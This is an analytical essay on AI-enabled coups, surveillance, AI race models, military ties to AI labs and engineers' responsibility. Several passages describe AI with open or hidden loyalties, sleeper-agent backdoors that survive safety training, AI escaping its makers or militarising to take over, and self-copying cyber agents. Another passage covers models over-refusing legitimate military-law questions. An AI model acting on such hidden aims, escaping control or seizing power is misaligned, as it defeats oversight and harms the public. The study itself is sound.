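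### AI-Enabled Coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a few people could use AI to seize power. The research group Forethought published it in April 2025. Davidson discusses it at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI. The paper identifies three risk factors.

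The simplest way is to build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president could order the armed forces to buy systems that obey the president personally, perhaps arguing that a clear chain of command is safer. If those systems later replaced enough soldiers, the president could use them to ignore an election or close the legislature. This would be a "self-coup", in which an officeholder seizes powers the office does not have. Generals could do something similar with the systems under their command.

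Hidden loyalty is harder to notice. A system might pass its tests and do its work well while secretly favouring a person or group. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. Nobody is known to have built a hidden loyalty into a deployed system, but experiments suggest that the worry is reasonable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a concealed harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. A year later, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

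The third factor is exclusive access to models that are good at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company might keep its strongest systems for internal use and acquire intelligence and cyber abilities that normally belong to states, without any democratic checks. Anyone who stole such a system could use it too. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes how a government might come to depend on the company. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, they will need AI to stop people who use AI. If one company's model, Claude for instance, were far ahead of the rest, the state could defend against it only by relying on that same model.

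| Risk factor | Who could exploit it most easily | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of state or a senior officer | Train government systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | A lab's leaders, a rogue employee or a foreign agent | Audit models for concealed aims; stop any one person from altering a model unseen |
| Exclusive access | The heads of a lab, alone or with officials | Disclose what internal models can do; give legislators, auditors and others access to them |

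Each safeguard has drawbacks. Telling an AI to obey the law helps least in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what the law requires, and a leader with a compliant legislature can change the law first. Cotra would require companies to sell anyone the models they use themselves. That would prevent a secret monopoly, but it would also give terrorists the models that labs currently restrict because of their biological and cyber abilities. Hadshar would share models widely only when that is safe, and otherwise only with trusted bodies such as Congress and outside auditors. This seems better, although someone has to decide which bodies to trust. Giving officials more control over the labs makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it also helps officials who want to stage one.

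People who already govern are probably the most likely to use strong AI to seize or keep power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous writer for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

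These numbers are largely guesses, as the essay acknowledges, and the simple model behind them relies on further guesses as inputs. The ranking is more persuasive. When Anthropic defied the Pentagon, the government punished it within days, and the company's only defence was to sue.

Human plotters would also have to trust their AI to hand over the power it seized. Cautious plotters might give up the idea if they could not be sure that the AI was aligned with them. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, but human conspirators would need to control the same weapons and bases, most of which still have people in them. The danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on how far armed forces automate, which governments can still decide.

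### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments already use AI to control their populations. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured whether this works in *AI-tocracy*, a large study of facial recognition in China. They used a worldwide database of news reports to count 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.

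A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings) led the security agencies to increase their purchases of facial recognition by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used weather, such as thunderstorms, which affects whether people protest but isn't affected by police purchases. They used software to find the weather conditions that predicted local unrest at times when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether those conditions produced less unrest in places where the security agencies had already bought more AI.

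An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that the result is due only to some places being richer or better run.

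The finding is strong evidence for a modest effect. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so something else about heavily policed places may explain part of the result. The estimate for facial recognition without cameras is also only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

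Two of their other results bear on the argument about soldiers and officials. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early case of a state needing fewer people to keep order. Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won a first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

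Reports from 2025 and 2026 show wider use of AI for surveillance but measure its effects less carefully. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to catch women who broke its headscarf law. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Language models could matter more than cameras in the long run, because they can read everyone's messages, a job that once needed many informers and clerks. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans because of this possibility.

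Surveillance does not always deter protest. Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march in 2025 and authorised the police to identify participants by facial recognition and fine them. More than 100,000 people marched anyway on 28 June, and the police later said they would not fine them. Iran's drones and cameras did not prevent nationwide protests that winter. The government crushed them in January 2026 by having its forces shoot thousands of people, which worked because enough of the humans in those forces obeyed.

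### Could such rule last for ever?

Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, the inner circle rebels, the people rise up or a foreign army invades. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could stop most of these events from ending a regime. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the work and all the fighting. AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely. And if one regime controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies.

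Some people might accept some concentration of power for the sake of safety. If there were only one AI project, its developers would face no pressure to neglect precautions to beat a rival. A single world power could not fight a great-power war, and fewer terrorists would get hold of dangerous models. Hadshar takes these benefits seriously but replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks. Competing to become the single world power would also make the AI race more reckless.

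To rule permanently, a regime would have to keep its annual risk of falling extremely low. If a regime has the same chance p of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 0.69 ÷ p years. That is about 17 years at a 4% annual risk and 34 years at 2%. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the risk would have to stay below 0.07% a year, through every change of ruler and technology. The evidence on facial recognition shows no effect close to that size. The case for permanent rule therefore depends on what much stronger AI might do, and on whether it would block every way of losing power at the same time.

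Foreign rivals are the most obvious obstacle to a world regime. The top labs are only a few months apart, according to Cotra, and Chinese labs trail them. But a short lead could become a large one if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose two projects follow the same path a year apart. The leader's AI is about 9% more capable if ability doubles every eight years, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every three months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a temporary leader could protect its position by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping national and international rules.

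A rival that is behind in AI could steal the leading model, hire away the leader's staff, form alliances or threaten war, and a nuclear-armed state is hard to conquer even for a more capable opponent. These threats make it unlikely that one clique could rule the world permanently, unless its lead grows very fast. They do much less to protect people from a clique that rules only their own country. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948 despite having far stronger enemies, and a regime with better AI could do so too.

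People outside such a regime could also put pressure on it through its need for chips and electricity. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company. A dictator who relied on AI police would need replacement chips within years, as well as workers to maintain the data centres and power stations, and those workers could strike. These needs would seriously limit a dictator in most countries today, though less so in the United States or China. The limits would weaken if robots could run the factories and power plants, so the argument that AI could make a regime permanent assumes that physical work is automated as well as office work.

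Splits among the rulers may be the most important objection, because insiders have usually been a dictator's greatest danger. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed only 32. AI that only disperses crowds therefore leaves the main threat in place. To make a ruler safe, it would also have to replace the generals, ministers and security chiefs who might turn against him.

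It could do much of that, but the ruler would then depend on whoever trains and updates the AI. A small group that shared control of it would have a strong incentive to fight over it. A sole ruler would still age, change their mind and have to choose an heir. A system that enforced the ruler's wishes after death would avoid succession disputes, but it would have to apply those wishes to situations the ruler never imagined, with nobody left who could correct it. No ruler has good evidence that an AI would do this faithfully for centuries.

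Courts and elections can stop a power grab early if people with guns respect them. They can also keep operating but lose most of their importance. In a scenario Hadshar described in an 80,000 Hours interview, Americans keep voting and grow rich, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

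South Korea's courts and legislature recently faced a self-coup. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff blocked their way, and within hours 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. In its ruling, the court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

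## Does military and corporate entanglement make malign use more likely?

A terrorist or a would-be dictator could misuse strong AI no matter who paid for its development. Military and corporate entanglement makes this more likely only if it has effects such as rushing developers, weakening a model's limits, hiding how people use the model or helping it spread. Evidence can count for or against these causal claims.

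Much of the wider argument about AI and human survival is of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risks. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and seldom over current facts.

### A race in which careful teams are slower

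*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

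Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's ability, and that the leader is ahead by d. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It values its own success at 1, so it expects almost s − d.

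Overtaking pays if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower to overtake:

s = min(1, d/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If hostility rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A leader can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the level of hostility.

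Extra teams make this kind of race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in ability. If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1 and hostility is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 89% with eight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes a similar result to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. These results make the Pentagon's move from one classified supplier to eight look worrying, although some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

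Military money could make the race either more or less dangerous. Armed forces may see a rival's success as a defeat, which raises e. But a government could also reduce the danger by giving one project enough money to secure a comfortable lead, or by merging competing projects. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

The model also leaves out malign use. Its disasters are accidents caused by a winner who skimped on precautions. Counting security and customer checks as part of "safety" would undermine the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, since a terrorist could use the second-best system. The model has no regulator either, and all teams are equally hostile to one another. Later models share some of these simplifications. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two evenly matched players, but acknowledges that the real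 race may include companies and smaller states.

### Can rivals hold back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not react to each other over time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading AI model is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Although the firms care only about profit, they hold back when this risk is high. They race when it is low, and at levels in between they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

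The risk of disaster may have to be quite high before the firms profit from restraint. Suppose that their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. If the risk is constant, the model implies that holding back is better for them only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. They would accept a 4% risk each year because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

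Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the earlier model, with two teams and full hostility, the chance of disaster is 67% if each team knows only its own ability, the same as when both abilities are known. It falls to 50% if neither team knows even its own ability, but a secret military project is closer to the case where each team knows only its own.

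There is some evidence of military pressure for speed. The Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on AI and data on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he ordered monthly measurements of how quickly projects deploy AI, and that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". In May 2025, he had cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to about half its size.

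Delay can also kill soldiers, and the Pentagon is notoriously slow to buy software. But a department that measures speed every month and treats testing as an obstacle will probably get less reliable systems sooner. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* makes the same criticism. This is stronger evidence for a risk of accidents than for a risk of malign use, because poor testing does not give anyone hostile aims.

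Pressure to move fast also comes from outside the armed forces. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development of the most capable models so that safety research can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' leaders had said they would welcome a slower race, but this was easy to say because no one was about to impose one.

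### Fewer refusals for one customer

Armed forces have a respectable reason to want models that refuse less. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested a range of models on questions that were legitimate under military doctrine. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model declined some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of phrases such as "hostile intent". A Qwen model declined some about the law of neutrality. A model that won't discuss that law can't help an officer who is trying to obey it. These are small or older models, though, and newer ones may do better.

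If a company removes refusals from a military copy of a model, the public copy still has them, just as Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos. So even if OpenAI had agreed to the "minimal refusal rates" the Pentagon wanted, a terrorist with an ordinary account would have gained nothing directly.

A military contract could have indirect effects. Somebody could leak the military copy, or other governments and police forces could demand the same terms once one customer has them. Training can also change a model in ways its designers don't intend. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code led it to express hostile opinions. Such unintended changes would mostly affect the military's own copy. There is no well-documented case of a military contract weakening the limits on a company's public model.

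*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing only the refusals that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, keeping the rest, and guarding the resulting models closely. This seems a sensible compromise for ordinary work, but it is less reassuring if the mission itself is unlawful. The strongest objection to a compliant military model is therefore that its own commanders might misuse it.

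### Who can notice misuse on a secret network?

A company can search the records of its ordinary service for misuse, as Anthropic did with the data thief and the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025. Anthropic could not do the same on the Pentagon's classified networks. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon also plans to run other commercial models on those networks, including xAI's Grok.

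A few people can still notice misuse. Soldiers see what they and their colleagues do, and some company engineers have security clearances. Inspectors general can investigate, and congressional committees can ask questions in private. But each of these people depends in some way on the government they are watching. In January 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Anyone who takes classified evidence to a newspaper also risks prison.

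The National Security Agency's phone records programme shows how long secrecy can protect a contested use of technology. From 2006 the agency collected records of Americans' calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. Senators on the intelligence committee knew about the programme but could not tell the public. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

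Supporters of secret oversight can fairly reply that judges and senators did know about the programme, that officials were collecting the records to look for terrorists, and that armies cannot fight if enemies can read their plans. These are reasons for some secrecy, but they do not explain why the safeguards themselves should be secret, as they are in OpenAI's contract. An enemy would learn very little from a rule such as "two people must approve every target".

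### Theft, leaks and sales

A trained model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a military language model, but other military secrets have leaked. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, give the example of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, hoping to create a more balanced world. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories, whereas the thief of a model would need only enough computers to run it.

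The closest modern precedent is EternalBlue, a secret tool the NSA built to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. After an anonymous group published it in April 2017, it directly made other people's attacks more damaging. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Russian military hackers used it in June.

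Companies can also sell dangerous tools legally. NSO Group, an Israeli company that needs permission from Israel's defence ministry to export, sold the phone spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. A cleared AI supplier could similarly develop surveillance or targeting systems for one army and then sell them to other governments. Export controls might stop the sale, unless the exporting government wanted to please the buyer.

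MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* discusses Dubber and Lazar's warning about military cyber agents that could copy themselves across many computers. A commander who released such an agent might be unable to recall it, and its victims could capture and study a copy.

The spread of AI advances can also have benefits. Yann LeCun, one of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied, argued that AI breakthroughs will travel quickly through the industry, so no single actor will gain a lasting advantage. Such spread makes world domination less likely but terrorism more likely. People who fear tyranny most may therefore welcome leaks that would alarm people who fear a pandemic more. In theory, espionage could also make a race less attractive, since a country gains little from a lead that its rival can steal.

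### Does every bid for dominance turn military?

In a chapter of a book edited by Yampolskiy, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI with far-reaching goals would have to overcome anyone who could stop it, including its owners, governments, rival developers and other AIs. It would need ways to kill opponents or bend their will without negotiating, which is how they define militarisation. Even an AI that wanted to help humanity might start a war to stop a rival from ruining its plans.

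Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that rebels early must escape its makers and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program, while self-improvement takes time and more computing power. An AI whose owners help it avoids both problems. They conclude that the winner will probably be a project whose owners want power and support the AI's rise, most likely a military one. If the advantage became obvious, governments might seize civilian research, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. The project would probably work in secret, because a weaker nuclear power that learned of it might attack first.

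The conclusion is partly true by definition. If every way of forcing people to obey counts as military, any bid for dominance must be military. The claim that helpful owners give an AI an advantage is more interesting, and fits the fear that people will use AI to take power, rather than machines rebelling. But neither step shows that a Pentagon contract makes anyone want to dominate the world. If the argument is right, a company with that ambition would turn military no matter who funded it, so entanglement would be a result of the ambition rather than its cause.

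Events so far fit the argument only loosely. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have been a mild form of seizure, but excluded the company instead. The leading projects are still commercial. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves suggest peaceful alternatives, such as a global ban, a limited AI under international control that prevents dangerous rivals, or a large number of AIs that keep one another in check.

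### The case for involving the state

A company answers mainly to its owners and customers. The armed forces of a democracy answer to elected leaders, a legislature that controls their budget and military courts that can imprison soldiers for war crimes. If strong AI is going to be a weapon anyway, it seems better under those controls than under a chief executive's personal judgement. This is a good argument where the controls work, but they depend on officials willing to say no. In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

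Armed forces may also guard dangerous models better than companies do. They vet their staff, isolate their networks and hunt for spies. OpenAI, by contrast, could not keep its own agents out of its internal systems in July 2026. Although secrets have leaked, no terrorist is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon in about eighty years. A model file is much easier to copy than a bomb, but this record is still the strongest reason to think state involvement could reduce the danger from small groups.

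Military money pays for defences as well. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones. The repairs benefit anyone who uses the software and installs them promptly, including people who would refuse a military contract.

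Supporters of military AI add that rivals will not stop, so if democratic countries gave it up, the most advanced weapons might belong to unaccountable governments. This is a persuasive reason to have some military AI, but a weaker reason to race towards strong AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war by racing, or win and then lose control of the superintelligence it built. They also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push might prompt it to start.

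Several models suggest that rivals can sometimes stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. In a model by Stafford and Trager (2022), the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader cheats, which deters cheating. When the prize is large, this bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. The politics are less promising. The Star reported at the start of October 2026 that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi.

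In about 2017, Patrick Sullivan, then a lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College, predicted in an essay for its online journal, War Room, that superintelligent AI would emerge outside the military-industrial complex. He reasoned that technology companies had more money, could move people and ideas around freely, and had products that improved as millions of people used them. He expected these companies to pursue profit and growth, which might not match the interests of the United States. He thought a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity without malice, for instance by competing with people for resources.

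Sullivan correctly predicted that companies would build the most capable systems, when many people expected secret government laboratories to be ahead. His essay is mostly about misalignment, so it is little help on malign use. He also thought it very unlikely that the US government could direct the companies' research. The government has since shown that it can punish a company severely, but Anthropic kept building more powerful models throughout the dispute. In his view, the danger comes from the companies and the military should be preparing to defend against it, which would be hard if the military bought its defences from those same companies.

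### What 272 experts expected

In a recent survey, AI experts placed weapons and concentrated power near the top of a list of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause harm of various sizes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

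| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if little changes | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together for their order to mean much. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk, and 23.5% included centralisation of power. Racing had one of the largest falls between the two scenarios, so the experts apparently think sensible policy could greatly reduce this risk.

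The experts surveyed held developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable and much less responsible. They assigned little responsibility to companies that supply chips, computing power or data. The survey had no separate category for armed forces, so it cannot show how much responsibility the experts would have given to a military customer.

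These probabilities are probably too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues point out that such specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than forecasters with good records. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than a million deaths. Most importantly for the question of entanglement, "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national weapons programmes and lone criminals, so an expert who chose it may not have been worried about the military.

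### Which links have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for secrecy and spread, although it comes mostly from surveillance and hacking tools rather than AI models. The argument that racing causes disaster is theoretical. The Pentagon does demand speed, but nobody has measured how that affects misuse.

| Proposed link | Kind of support | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy hides contested or unlawful use | Evidence | The NSA's phone records; Anthropic's inability to see military use of Claude |
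| Tools made for states spread to others | Evidence | EternalBlue and Pegasus, but no known theft of a military model |
| Racing makes developers less careful | Mainly models | Armstrong and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh, who also show when rivals hold back |
| Fewer refusals for the military weaken limits for everyone | Neither | Plausible indirect routes, with no documented case |
| Military funding leads to a bid for dominance | Neither | Turchin and Denkenberger's verbal argument, which concerns AIs and owners who already want power |

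The answer therefore depends on who would misuse the AI. Secrecy mainly helps officials who already command the armed forces, and entanglement probably makes serious abuse easier for them. It could hinder or help terrorists, because military security and defensive research make their work harder, but one bad leak could give them a system that no company would have sold them.

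## Do researchers and engineers share responsibility?

An official who uses an AI system unlawfully on a secret network bears most of the blame for the harm. The people who built the system may bear some of it too. The usual argument for this has four premises:

- Researchers and engineers contribute causally, because the system would not exist, or would work less well, without them.
- They can foresee that someone will use their work in this way.
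- They have alternatives, such as other employers, sponsors or research problems.
- They benefit, through pay, grants, equipment and prestige.

By this argument, researchers and engineers share responsibility for the harm, though less than the people who order it. An unstated assumption is that the use of their work is wrong, so someone who thinks a war is just can accept all four premises and feel proud of the work.

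The premise about benefit matters least, because a volunteer who wrote software for a death squad would be as guilty as a paid programmer. But money can make it harder for people to judge their own work honestly. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, cites a 2021 computer engineering graduate who thought arms makers' salaries overcome many of people's moral objections to the work.

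Researchers and engineers have more alternatives in some fields and periods than in others. AI researchers in the 1960s could find few sponsors other than ARPA. In the early 2000s, according to The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*, many roboticists thought they could hardly compete without military support. Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon did without it, but said that far more of his colleagues took military money. Someone who trains models in 2026 and could work at several labs has an easier choice.

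### Blame for the past and duties now

People can have a duty to act even if they deserve no blame. As a student in the 1940s, the American botanist Arthur Galston studied a chemical that made soybeans flower sooner and, in large doses, lose their leaves. Military scientists built on such work to develop defoliants, including Agent Orange, which American aircraft sprayed over Vietnam. Galston could not have foreseen the spraying, but once he knew about it he campaigned against it, and the US government suspended the use of Agent Orange in 1970. He concluded that a scientist's responsibility doesn't end with publication.

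The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who must pay for a harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum puts more emphasis on accountability, which means being answerable for one's actions. Engineers who don't have to pay for a harm may still have a duty to explain their actions to the public.

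It is harder to see how a whole community could be responsible. A person can decide to stop, and so can a company, through its board, but AI researchers as a group can't decide anything. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, describes a related puzzle: a genocide seems to be a different wrong from the murders that make it up, yet no individual contributor has committed the whole of it.

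The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that if strangers on an underground train could easily stop a murder by acting together, they may be to blame for failing to organise themselves. The technical community is much better organised than those strangers. Its conferences accept and reject papers, its societies write codes of conduct, and its universities decide whether to allow secret research. It therefore seems fair to expect these institutions to debate military work and set rules for it. But it would be unfair to blame a researcher who studies crop disease for a targeting system just because its designer attends the same conference.

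### Five views of what responsibility requires

According to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, helped develop an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the atomic scientists had handed unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

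Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so he was protesting only "pro forma". He hoped to make other scientists think about what they would do. He also wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. He was wrong, since armies now use them against specific military targets and to shoot down other missiles. If a leading expert on control systems could misjudge their uses so badly, engineers should be modest about their predictions.

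In *Pure Science*, the Trotskyist critic Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener partly agreed. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that suppressing the new science would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended explaining it to the public and working in fields far from war, such as physiology.

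Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do, even if they can. He had come to MIT in 1963, when military money was driving AI research, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. After writing the chatbot ELIZA, he became one of the field's best-known critics. Downes, a writer on education technology, quotes him on two kinds of project that people should reject: those that would disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and those with side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable.

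Weizenbaum gave speech recognition as an example of a project that failed his second test, which ruled out work with irreversible and unforeseeable effects. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, he argued that it might be too expensive even for a large hospital, that the Navy might use it to control ships, and that governments might use it to monitor telephone calls. He was right about the calls, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was turning recorded speech into searchable text. But speech recognition became cheap, and it helps millions of people, including many who can't type. Banning everything that fails this test would have stopped most important inventions.

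Weizenbaum's criticism of "instrumental reason" has lasted better. He meant reasoning about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is right. Another set of slides, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises his example of some American scientists who opposed the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed widespread use of landmines instead. Engineers who object to an autonomous weapon only because it is unreliable take the same risk today, because they will have no objection left once someone makes it reliable.

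*Computing, research, and war*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in the late 1980s, takes a milder view. It argues that computer professionals have responsibilities to society because their specialised knowledge gives them power. It asks them to pay attention to the political context, reflect on their own work and debate it openly. It does not ask them to refuse military money or jobs, though it considers some people justified in doing so. Its authors had taught a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, and one of their students had not realised how much advances in computing mattered to the armed forces.

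*A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism* (2026) argues that engineering students should take an active and informed interest in university militarism, because American engineers enable many of the largest military contractors. People on both sides of the debate can accept this duty, even if the debate itself goes on for decades without changing anything. Universities still seem to neglect it.

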